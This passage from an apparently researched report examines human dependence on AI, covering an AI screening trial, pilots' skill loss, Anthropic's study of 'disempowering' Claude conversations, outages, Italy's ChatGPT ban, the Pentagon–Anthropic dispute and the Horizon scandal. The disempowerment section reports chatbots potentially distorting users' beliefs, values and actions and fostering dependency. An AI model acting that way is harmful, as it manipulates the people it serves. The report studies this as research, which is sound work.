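In experiments with planted errors, radiologists often accepted wrong AI suggestions, but in this trial radiologists and a real AI system together found more cancers with no more false alarms. The trial's main outcome, shown in the second row, was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings. The trial showed that these cancers were at most 18% more common with AI, within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance, but it did not show that they were less common.

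Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so its results don't show how often early detection saved lives or how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

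It was also not designed to find out whether radiologists get worse without AI. It is relevant to dependence mainly because it found a lower workload with AI. Suppose a screening programme has just enough staff to read 1,000 mammograms a week twice, or 2,000 readings. With AI it needs only about 1,120 readings, and it lets its staff shrink to match. If the AI then fails, the remaining radiologists can still read every mammogram once, but they can give only about 12% of them a second reading. Screening would continue at a lower standard, if the radiologists can still read well unaided. A programme that let AI clear mammograms without any human reader would have much less capacity to read them if the AI failed.

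### Airline pilots

Aviation has used automation for far longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with all the automatic flight controls off.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While approaching the airport area, they strayed from an assigned altitude 10% of the time when flying by hand and 2% of the time on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble with the mental side of flying, such as working out where the aircraft was without a map display. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet, compared with an average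 miss of about 730 feet when flying by hand. The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts for faulty instruments, and pilots had difficulty recognising the faults on their own. An endoscopist whose software is off has a similar problem, since nothing on the screen marks where she should look.

The pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight about 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Their performance on the mental tasks was linked to how often their minds wandered under automation. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. This is a more hopeful version of Bainbridge's argument, since pilots could get some of their practice from supervising the automation well.

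The study included only 16 pilots and had no earlier test of them, so it can't show whether their skills had faded or the tasks had always been harder. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had survived well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. Some office work may follow the same pattern. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

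US rules on recent flying experience reflect this difference, according to Casner and colleagues. A pilot who flies by looking outside, without passengers, can go almost two years without practice, while one who flies on instruments, which takes more mental work, can go only six months. These rules address pilots who stop flying, but an airline pilot may fly every week and hardly ever navigate without a computer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. That is sensible, but pilots who steer by hand while a computer plots the route are practising the skill that had declined least. They also need to practise navigating without the computer, preferably in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm.

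## Usage records and surveys

The Polish and Norwegian studies of endoscopists followed 32 doctors in total. Studies that small can show what happens when people lose an AI system, but not how many people rely on one heavily. Researchers have studied that question using surveys and AI companies' records of millions of conversations.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

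They looked for conversations that could leave a person "situationally disempowered", which can happen in three ways. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- *Reality distortion*: the chatbot convinces her that the forest is only scrubland.
- *Value judgement distortion*: it pressures her into ranking economic needs above the environment, although she doesn't really believe that.
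- *Action distortion*: she is short of time and lets it write her comment to the planners, and the comment doesn't express her view.

One AI model screened out conversations where none of this was likely, such as purely technical ones. A second model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of *potential*, the chance that the conversation would distort the person's beliefs, values or actions. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which may make distortion more likely. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

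| Rating | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: vulnerability (here, personal distress or crisis) | 1 in 300 |
| Amplifying factor: attachment to the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Amplifying factor: reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
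| Amplifying factor: treating the chatbot as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Each kind of severe potential appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Together, they may have appeared in as many as 1 in 700, if no conversation showed more than one kind. Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

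### Signs of dependence in the conversations

Of the seven ratings, "reliance and dependency" is the closest to dependence as a lasting state. In severe cases, people seemed unable to get through the day without Claude. For example, they asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. About 1 conversation in 150 had mild signs of dependency, somewhat more than 1 in 500 had moderate signs, and about 99% had none.

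Someone who relies heavily on a chatbot may still have a substitute for it. Most people in the moderate and severe cases had some human support, though with gaps. About a quarter had lost or rejected theirs, and these cases make up roughly 1 in 1,600 of all conversations. These people would probably suffer most if Claude became unavailable.

These rates provide very little information about dependence at work. Software development accounted for about 40% of the conversations, and a programmer who could no longer write code without Claude would mostly ask it technical questions. The screening would have removed many of those conversations, and the rest might look ordinary.

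*A rate at scale.* Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and one in 1,000 is of some troubling kind. That makes

100,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 100,000 troubling conversations a day

Sharma and colleagues assume the same daily total and estimate that 76,000 conversations a day have severe reality distortion potential. Severe reliance and dependency, at a rate of 1 in 2,500 conversations, would appear in 40,000 a day.

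The number of dependent people is harder to estimate. If everyone behind those 40,000 conversations had ten of them a day, there would be only 4,000 such people. But someone who can't manage without the chatbot may also ask it for a recipe, and that conversation would show no sign of her dependence. The share of users who are dependent could therefore be higher or lower than the share of conversations that show dependence.

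Rare cases are also hard to count accurately. In a test, more than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 5,000 as severe, half of the cases of severe reliance it recorded would be false. It also made some obvious mistakes, such as counting conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master" as cases of users submitting to Claude. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture, not precise rates.

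### Potential and harm

A conversation can have high disempowerment potential without doing any harm. Sharma and colleagues compare such a conversation to a visit to the doctor, who controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes how he understands his illness. A good doctor doesn't mislead the patient, though he easily could. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister may send one that says exactly what she wanted to say.

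Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted and the user had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, and no signs of distorted value judgements. They think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the AI may also have flagged harm where there was none.

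Their definition of disempowerment leaves out some losses that matter for dependence. By that definition, deskilling disempowers people only if they needed the skill to perceive the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost no power. This seems right as an account of empowerment, but a sailor who isn't disempowered in their sense can still depend completely on her GPS, and she is in trouble if it fails.

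### Approval and the trend over time

People can rate a conversation with Claude thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds, received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that people had acted or judged against their own values, but this is to be expected because those signs often included expressions of regret. Ratings were still above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

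A company that trained its chatbot to earn approval might therefore make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, and used the preference model to choose among its replies. This barely changed how often the answers were disempowering, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't strongly encourage such answers but may not remove them.

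Across more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because more of the conversations were about personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it.

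Nobody knows what caused the increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started sending ratings. Better models could also cause such an increase without any change in how people use them. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 ratings are for troubling conversations and most of the other 950 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model halves those 950, the troubling share rises from 5% to 9.5%, although there are still 50 troubling conversations. Signs of actual harm also increased in summer 2025 but had become less common again by the end of the period.

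### Workers and clinicians

A conversation record doesn't show how carefully someone thought before accepting an answer. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, about this. The workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

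That could be complacency or a sensible response to a tool that does the task well, and the survey didn't measure whether people's confidence was justified. Participants also described a shift from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work. Someone could become worse at solving problems but better at checking solutions, like the radiologist who gets better at spotting her software's errors.

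In a US survey from June 2026, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they were worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI, according to Lenharo. This is useful for hospitals to know, because worried staff may welcome time to practise without AI. But the survey is poor evidence of how many clinicians have lost skills, since a physician who has never used AI might worry because she read about the Polish endoscopists.

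People can also misjudge their own abilities, as the maths students who practised with GPT-4 did. A hospital could check whether its doctors do the same by asking them how well they expect to work without AI and then testing them. If the worried doctors did no worse than the confident ones, worry would not be a useful measure of deskilling, though it might still be a good reason to offer practice.

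### Young people

Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, puts the number of participants at 15,925. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% of participants had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

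In the United States, Canada and Britain, only about 20% of the young people used AI every day, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Daily use was higher in Japan and Italy (around 35%) and in Brazil (almost 40%). The 33% who had used AI as a companion could include people who tried it once out of curiosity. In most countries, companion users were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or low one.

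Most of the 33% who had used AI as a companion also had a friend to turn to. About 93% of all participants reported at least one strong friendship with someone they saw in person. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used AI as a companion, about 26% of participants would still have had both, or nearly four in five of the companion users. This makes the 33% figure less alarming, but it doesn't prove that these people would be fine without AI, since a friend may be unavailable in the middle of the night or a question may be too embarrassing to ask one.

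The survey also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend. The researchers warned that this doesn't show which came first. Lonely people may turn to AI, talking to AI may affect people's social lives, or something else may explain both. Following the same people over several years would help separate these explanations, particularly if some started or stopped using AI.

### How experts rank the risk

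Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see the group's answers and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

Two of the risks concern dependence. "Overreliance and unsafe use" is broader than the usual meaning of overreliance, because it includes emotional and material dependence on AI, as well as trust that a criminal could exploit. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand key decisions to AI and may become "cognitively enfeebled". It also covers decisions made by AI that reduce human control.

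Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by expected severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Loss of human agency was outside the top five on both measures. Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power were in the top five on both.

The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to lead to a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimates averaged between about 5% and 10% for both overreliance and loss of agency, and above 10% for five other risks. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. It is much easier to imagine overreliance causing the financial loss, which makes even a 5% estimate less surprising. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher probabilities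 to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do.

The gap between eighth and 20th place may have several causes. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew well (111 claimed expertise in overreliance), whereas everyone could choose any risk as a top concern. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but not lost skills. An expert who expected millions of people to become worse at reasoning would have had to express that as deaths, financial loss or another harm on the scale. Dependence may also take longer than five years to do serious damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may suit security disasters better than gradual social change.

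So the low rank is some evidence that experts don't expect overreliance to cause a disaster by 2030, but much weaker evidence about whether they expect people to become dependent. They did rate health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, because mistakes there can harm patients immediately.

### What large companies disclose

Companies that saw dependence on AI as a serious business risk might be expected to tell their investors. In a companion study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 large companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. The sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900.

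Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%), which implies about 65% of those outside the top 100. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Neither overreliance nor loss of human agency was among the five. Regulators can punish companies for discrimination and privacy breaches, which may partly explain why those risks get more attention.

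A company's silence about overreliance doesn't prove that it has no fallback, and mentioning the risk doesn't mean it has acted, so outsiders can't tell which companies are prepared. Meanwhile, the share of American companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% to 42% between January and August 2026, according to US Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?*.

Company disclosures would be more useful to investors and regulators if they stated which functions would stop without AI, how long the company could carry on, and when it last tested this. A general statement that "staff may rely too much on AI" would be of little use to them. Requiring specific disclosures might also change companies' behaviour. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere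 in Europe, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues. Companies that had to publish the date of their last test without AI might well test more often.

### Whether people could stop

These records and surveys show that young people commonly ask AI for advice, and that severe dependence in daily life appears in few conversations with Claude. They also show widespread worry among American clinicians. None of them measures whether people could stop using AI. Two students who ask a chatbot for advice every day could look the same in this data, even if only one of them had someone else to ask.

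Researchers could measure dependence on chatbots directly by paying people to stop using them. In 2018, economists paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks and found that they used it less even after the payments ended. This suggests that some of their earlier use was habit, which they could give up fairly easily. A similar experiment with chatbots could record what people used instead, which tasks they abandoned, and whether the fourth week was easier than the first. The payment they demanded would also roughly show how much they expected to lose, though someone may ask for a lot of money to give up something merely enjoyable.

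Such an experiment would be much harder to run on a hospital or a bank, because patients and customers would bear some of the harm. A hospital could still practise without AI on a quiet day, with the software ready to switch back on. That would test whether its staff can do the work, but not whether they could cope with a long, unplanned outage.

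## Cases of outage, withdrawal and misplaced institutional trust

Real failures are the closest thing to an unplanned test of dependence on AI, which a hospital could never run on its patients. For each failure, it helps to know what people lost, what they could use instead and how long they took to recover. News reports usually cover the losses far better than the alternatives.

### Three chatbots on one morning

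On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a rival chatbot from the company SpaceXAI, all had trouble within the same few hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the companies' own accounts:

| Service | What went wrong | Stated cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Some users couldn't get in | Routing error | 34 minutes, then a second spell of errors |
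| Claude | More requests than usual failed, including in its coding tool | "Infrastructure issue" | Over by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time |
| Grok | Apps and developers' access stopped working | SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre | About three and a half hours for some services |

*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone drew more than 35,000 complaints in the United States. The complaints show that many people noticed the outage, but not that their work stopped. A programmer could write code by hand for half an hour, or answer email until the tool came back. Most office tasks can wait three hours, so an outage this short provides little evidence for or against dependence.

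The overlap between the outages is more worrying than their length. A firm that paid for both ChatGPT and Claude so that it could switch if one failed might have found both failing. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. If each were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year.

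Coincidence therefore looks unlikely on those invented figures, but the services could fail together without sharing any equipment. They are probably busy at the same times of day, and people who can't reach one chatbot may try another and overload it. SpaceXAI also apologised to "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that use its computing power. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open the possibility of a shared dependency that outsiders can't see. Such a dependency would matter to a customer choosing a second supplier as a backup.

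### Failures in ordinary software

The failures of November 2026 did more damage and, as far as anyone has established, didn't start with AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists them. On 11 November, a fault involving a server upgrade and an earlier network fix disrupted Microsoft's email and Teams software around the world. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments. The government said it had no sign that the outages were connected or deliberate, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

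These cases are evidence of dependence on shared software in general. They bear on AI in two indirect ways. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, went down along with email, so an organisation can lose its AI because something underneath it breaks. AI can also contribute to outages in organisations that don't use it. AI tools had recently helped find security holes in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and system owners hurried to install the repairs. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed those repairs for an outage on an internal network at the National Security Agency. (The agency itself mentioned only scheduled maintenance.)

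The FAA did have a fallback, which was to stop flights. That protected passengers, but airlines cancelled and delayed many flights while they recovered. Air travel can be stopped, but doing so is expensive, unlike stopping the processes that Bainbridge thought could simply shut themselves down.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Because the ban was sudden and affected one country, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used it as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe.

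*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used records of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that bypass censorship, such as Tor, which hides a user's location. So one fallback was to keep using ChatGPT despite the ban, and another was to work without it, as they had the previous autumn.

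The halving did not hold up well when Kreitmeir and Raschky enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. Perhaps the novices had been wasting time on bad suggestions, but the GitHub records don't show who had been using ChatGPT.

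Neither paper provides much evidence about dependence today, because ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it. That was too short a time for programmers to forget how to program, and few firms could have reorganised around it. A programmer who lost a coding agent in 2026 would lose a tool that can do a day's work at a stretch, and her employer may have set deadlines that assume she has it.

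### An accounting firm that dropped its software

Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a withdrawal after much longer use, at the accounting firm in Lenharo's article. The firm had used software to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, for more than a decade. By the time it dropped the software, its staff had forgotten how to do routine tasks.

The arithmetic is simple. A machine that costs €100,000 and lasts ten years loses €10,000 of value a year under the simplest method. It is probably easier to forget the surrounding rules, such as what to record when a client sells the machine halfway through the fourth year. Someone who has only approved the software's entries may never have learned these rules.

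Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the loss in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). As staff relied more on the software, they and their managers became complacent, let their skills slip and checked its output less carefully. Reliance and skill loss then reinforced each other, much as in the models of delegation. Workers and managers could both miss this while the software was running. The firm was therefore vulnerable even before it gave up the software, because its accountants were responsible for figures they would have struggled to correct.

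This is the clearest case of a fallback that only looked adequate. The firm still employed accountants, so anyone counting staff would have thought it could manage. An earlier paper on the firm, from 2018, described how its staff recovered, so the loss wasn't permanent. But the evidence comes from one firm with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how quickly people in general forget or relearn such work. The software also followed fixed rules. An AI system that handled unusual cases too would leave its users even less to practise on.

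Evidence of this kind is scarce. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations wrongly assume a system's effects end when it is withdrawn, and that lost skills, altered routines and bad data can outlast it. One of his examples is an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 and then abandoned because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Reporters covered the bias in detail, but Frimpong found no independent account of whether three years with the tool had changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants. He concedes that any lasting effect there is an inference.

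### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An organisation can also lose an AI system because of a disagreement with its supplier. The best-documented case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

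Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk in March.

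The department argued that a private supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. It said that safety restrictions might make a model stop working during an operation, and that it could no longer trust a company that had criticised it so publicly. Anthropic replied that today's AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates basic rights. It said it had never tried to interfere with particular operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

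Courts have disagreed about who was right. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She noted that Anthropic had no backdoor into the department's systems, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request (*The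 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

In Emerson's terms, each side had power over the other because each needed the other. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the department's terms, but its restrictions existed only in the contract. It could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used Claude. The department could do much more damage, and Anthropic says the designation cost the company billions of dollars in lost business. Still, a military that needs a contractor's permission for some uses of a system it relies on is dependent in a sense Pettit would recognise, however good the contractor's reasons.

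The department's conduct suggests that it could not stop using Claude immediately. As Anthropic pointed out in court, the government called the company a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A customer with a working substitute could have stopped using it that week.

The department stopped using Anthropic's tools about seven months after the president's order. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That made the deadline 2 September. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de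 utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using the tools.

In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. In September, Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Both statements can be true, because other companies sold capable models, but a model can be on the market before it works inside classified systems. Anthropic's top-secret clearance had taken 18 months of vetting. Even on the department's general AI portal, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

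It is hard to tell whether the military lost anything by switching. Michael said that people using Maven, a system for analysing intelligence, liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had good reason to say the switch went well. An unnamed official told Vincent that work he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. But he blamed the government's portal, where he couldn't build agents, rather than the loss of Claude.

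The case shows that a rich and determined customer can replace its AI supplier in well under a year when good rivals exist. It is a poor guide to a sudden cut-off, because the department kept Claude while it installed the replacements. A small hospital in the same position would have less money and much less influence over suppliers.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In these cases, people at least knew that they had lost something. The Horizon affair is the best-known example of an institution trusting a system that was wrong while it appeared to work. Horizon is accounting software, not AI. The UK Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999, with Fujitsu as the supplier. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, had to cover any missing money. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the money anyway.

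Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, had called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. In 2007 the High Court ordered him to pay back about £26,000, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. In 2025 a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the affair.

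The sub-postmasters had lost their independent record. A paper ledger can be searched for mistakes, but Fujitsu held Horizon's detailed data and a sub-postmaster could see only part of it, so she had only her word to fall back on. Putting this right took about twenty years. A High Court judge found in 2019 that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

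Automation bias probably explains some of the early Post Office cases. Suppose that in a typical year, the software wrongly reports a large shortfall at ten of 10,000 branches, and sub-postmasters steal at ten others. The software is right about 99.9% of branches, yet half of the people with a reported shortfall are innocent. It would be a serious mistake for a manager to conclude that a sub-postmaster must have taken the money because the computer is almost never wrong, though the reasoning feels like common sense. But people in experiments on automation bias had seconds or minutes to decide, while the Post Office had years and kept receiving complaints from people who didn't know one another.

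The law made the mistake much harder to correct. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. In the sub-postmasters' cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. The presumption wasn't solely to blame, though. Prosecutors had a duty to disclose material that would help the defence, and the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had breached that duty. If it had complied, many defendants could have challenged the presumption.

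Self-interest explains why the affair went on for so long. Notes of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, about a bug that had affected some 40 branches, record a warning that news of it could affect legal cases and encourage other branches to blame Horizon. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, told it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Nobody who read this advice could still have been innocently mistaken about the reliability of computers. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but the people it had already prosecuted did not learn of the advice until 2020.

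Bias therefore seems a reasonable explanation of how the affair started but a weak one of how it continued. Training managers to be sceptical of software might have saved the first few sub-postmasters, but it would not have made the Post Office disclose Clarke's advice to the others. Misplaced trust still mattered later, because the Post Office's denials worked partly because judges, ministers and journalists found a computer more believable than a shopkeeper.

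The lesson may not fully apply to AI. Fujitsu's engineers could find and record bugs in Horizon, whereas an AI system's mistake may not be traceable to a specific defect. On the other hand, most people have seen a chatbot get something wrong, so a court might be less willing to presume that AI is reliable.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a closer match because it involved a self-learning algorithm. According to Frimpong, the Dutch tax authority used the algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many fell into debt, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services took children from their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Switching off the algorithm repaired very little of this harm, and government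 reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. As with Horizon, the software was only part of the cause. It was used to select families for investigation, but officials read the law harshly and demanded that families repay everything over small mistakes.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that AI rules mostly cover whether a system is accurate, fair and well supervised, and neglect what happens to a service when the system is gone. A bank can meet every such rule and still have no way to process payments without one supplier's model. The paper is mainly about British finance, where a survey published in November 2024 found that about three quarters of firms already used AI.

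Shelby sorts AI systems by how important they are to a service and by what could replace them. A *substitutable* system has a rival that the firm could adopt in acceptable time. A *degradable* one has a slower or simpler alternative, such as a call centre or an older program. An *irreducible* one has neither. He worries most about systems that are both important and irreducible, and he points out that a firm can create one by accident. In his example, a bank replaces a rule-based program for monitoring transactions with an AI model and then scraps the old program.

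Shelby's main argument is that a firm gains no protection from a fallback that is "documented but not resourced". Employees count as a backup only if they are available, can still do the work without AI and practise often enough to keep that ability. Suppose a bank's plan says that 40 employees can answer all 1,000 of its daily customer queries if its chatbot fails. Five years later, the plan is unchanged, but only 16 of those employees are left, and they can answer 400 queries a day. If the chatbot then fails, the backlog grows by 600 queries a day. A bank with a limit of 1,500 unanswered queries would reach it halfway through the third day.

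Shelby offers invented examples rather than data, but the accounting firm's case supports his claim. The firm had staff who lacked the skill, which only a rehearsal would have revealed. Airline pilots need to practise navigating without a computer for much the same reason. But the claim needs qualifying because, as his own categories show, a fallback doesn't have to be human. It can be a second supplier, an old program that someone keeps up to date, or simply stopping, as the FAA did.

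He also gives no method for deciding how much a fallback is worth. If the bank's 24 missing employees would cost £40,000 each per year, keeping them would cost £960,000 a year. If a long failure is likely once in ten years, the employees would need to prevent about £9.6 million of harm in each failure to justify the expense. That may be realistic for payments, but surely not for a tool that summarises meetings.

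British banks and insurers must already identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption they will accept. They must also show that they could stay within these limits in a severe but plausible crisis. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. According to Shelby, both sets of rules apply to AI as to any other technology, but many firms seem not to have added their AI systems to the list.

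These rules work best for systems that visibly stop. An AI model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, perhaps because its customers have changed or its supplier has updated it. Horizon would have done well on any test that measured only whether it was running. Shelby wants firms to set limits on errors as well as on downtime, and to regularly test their systems on questions with known answers. He admits this is much harder when the model belongs to a supplier who can alter it without notice.

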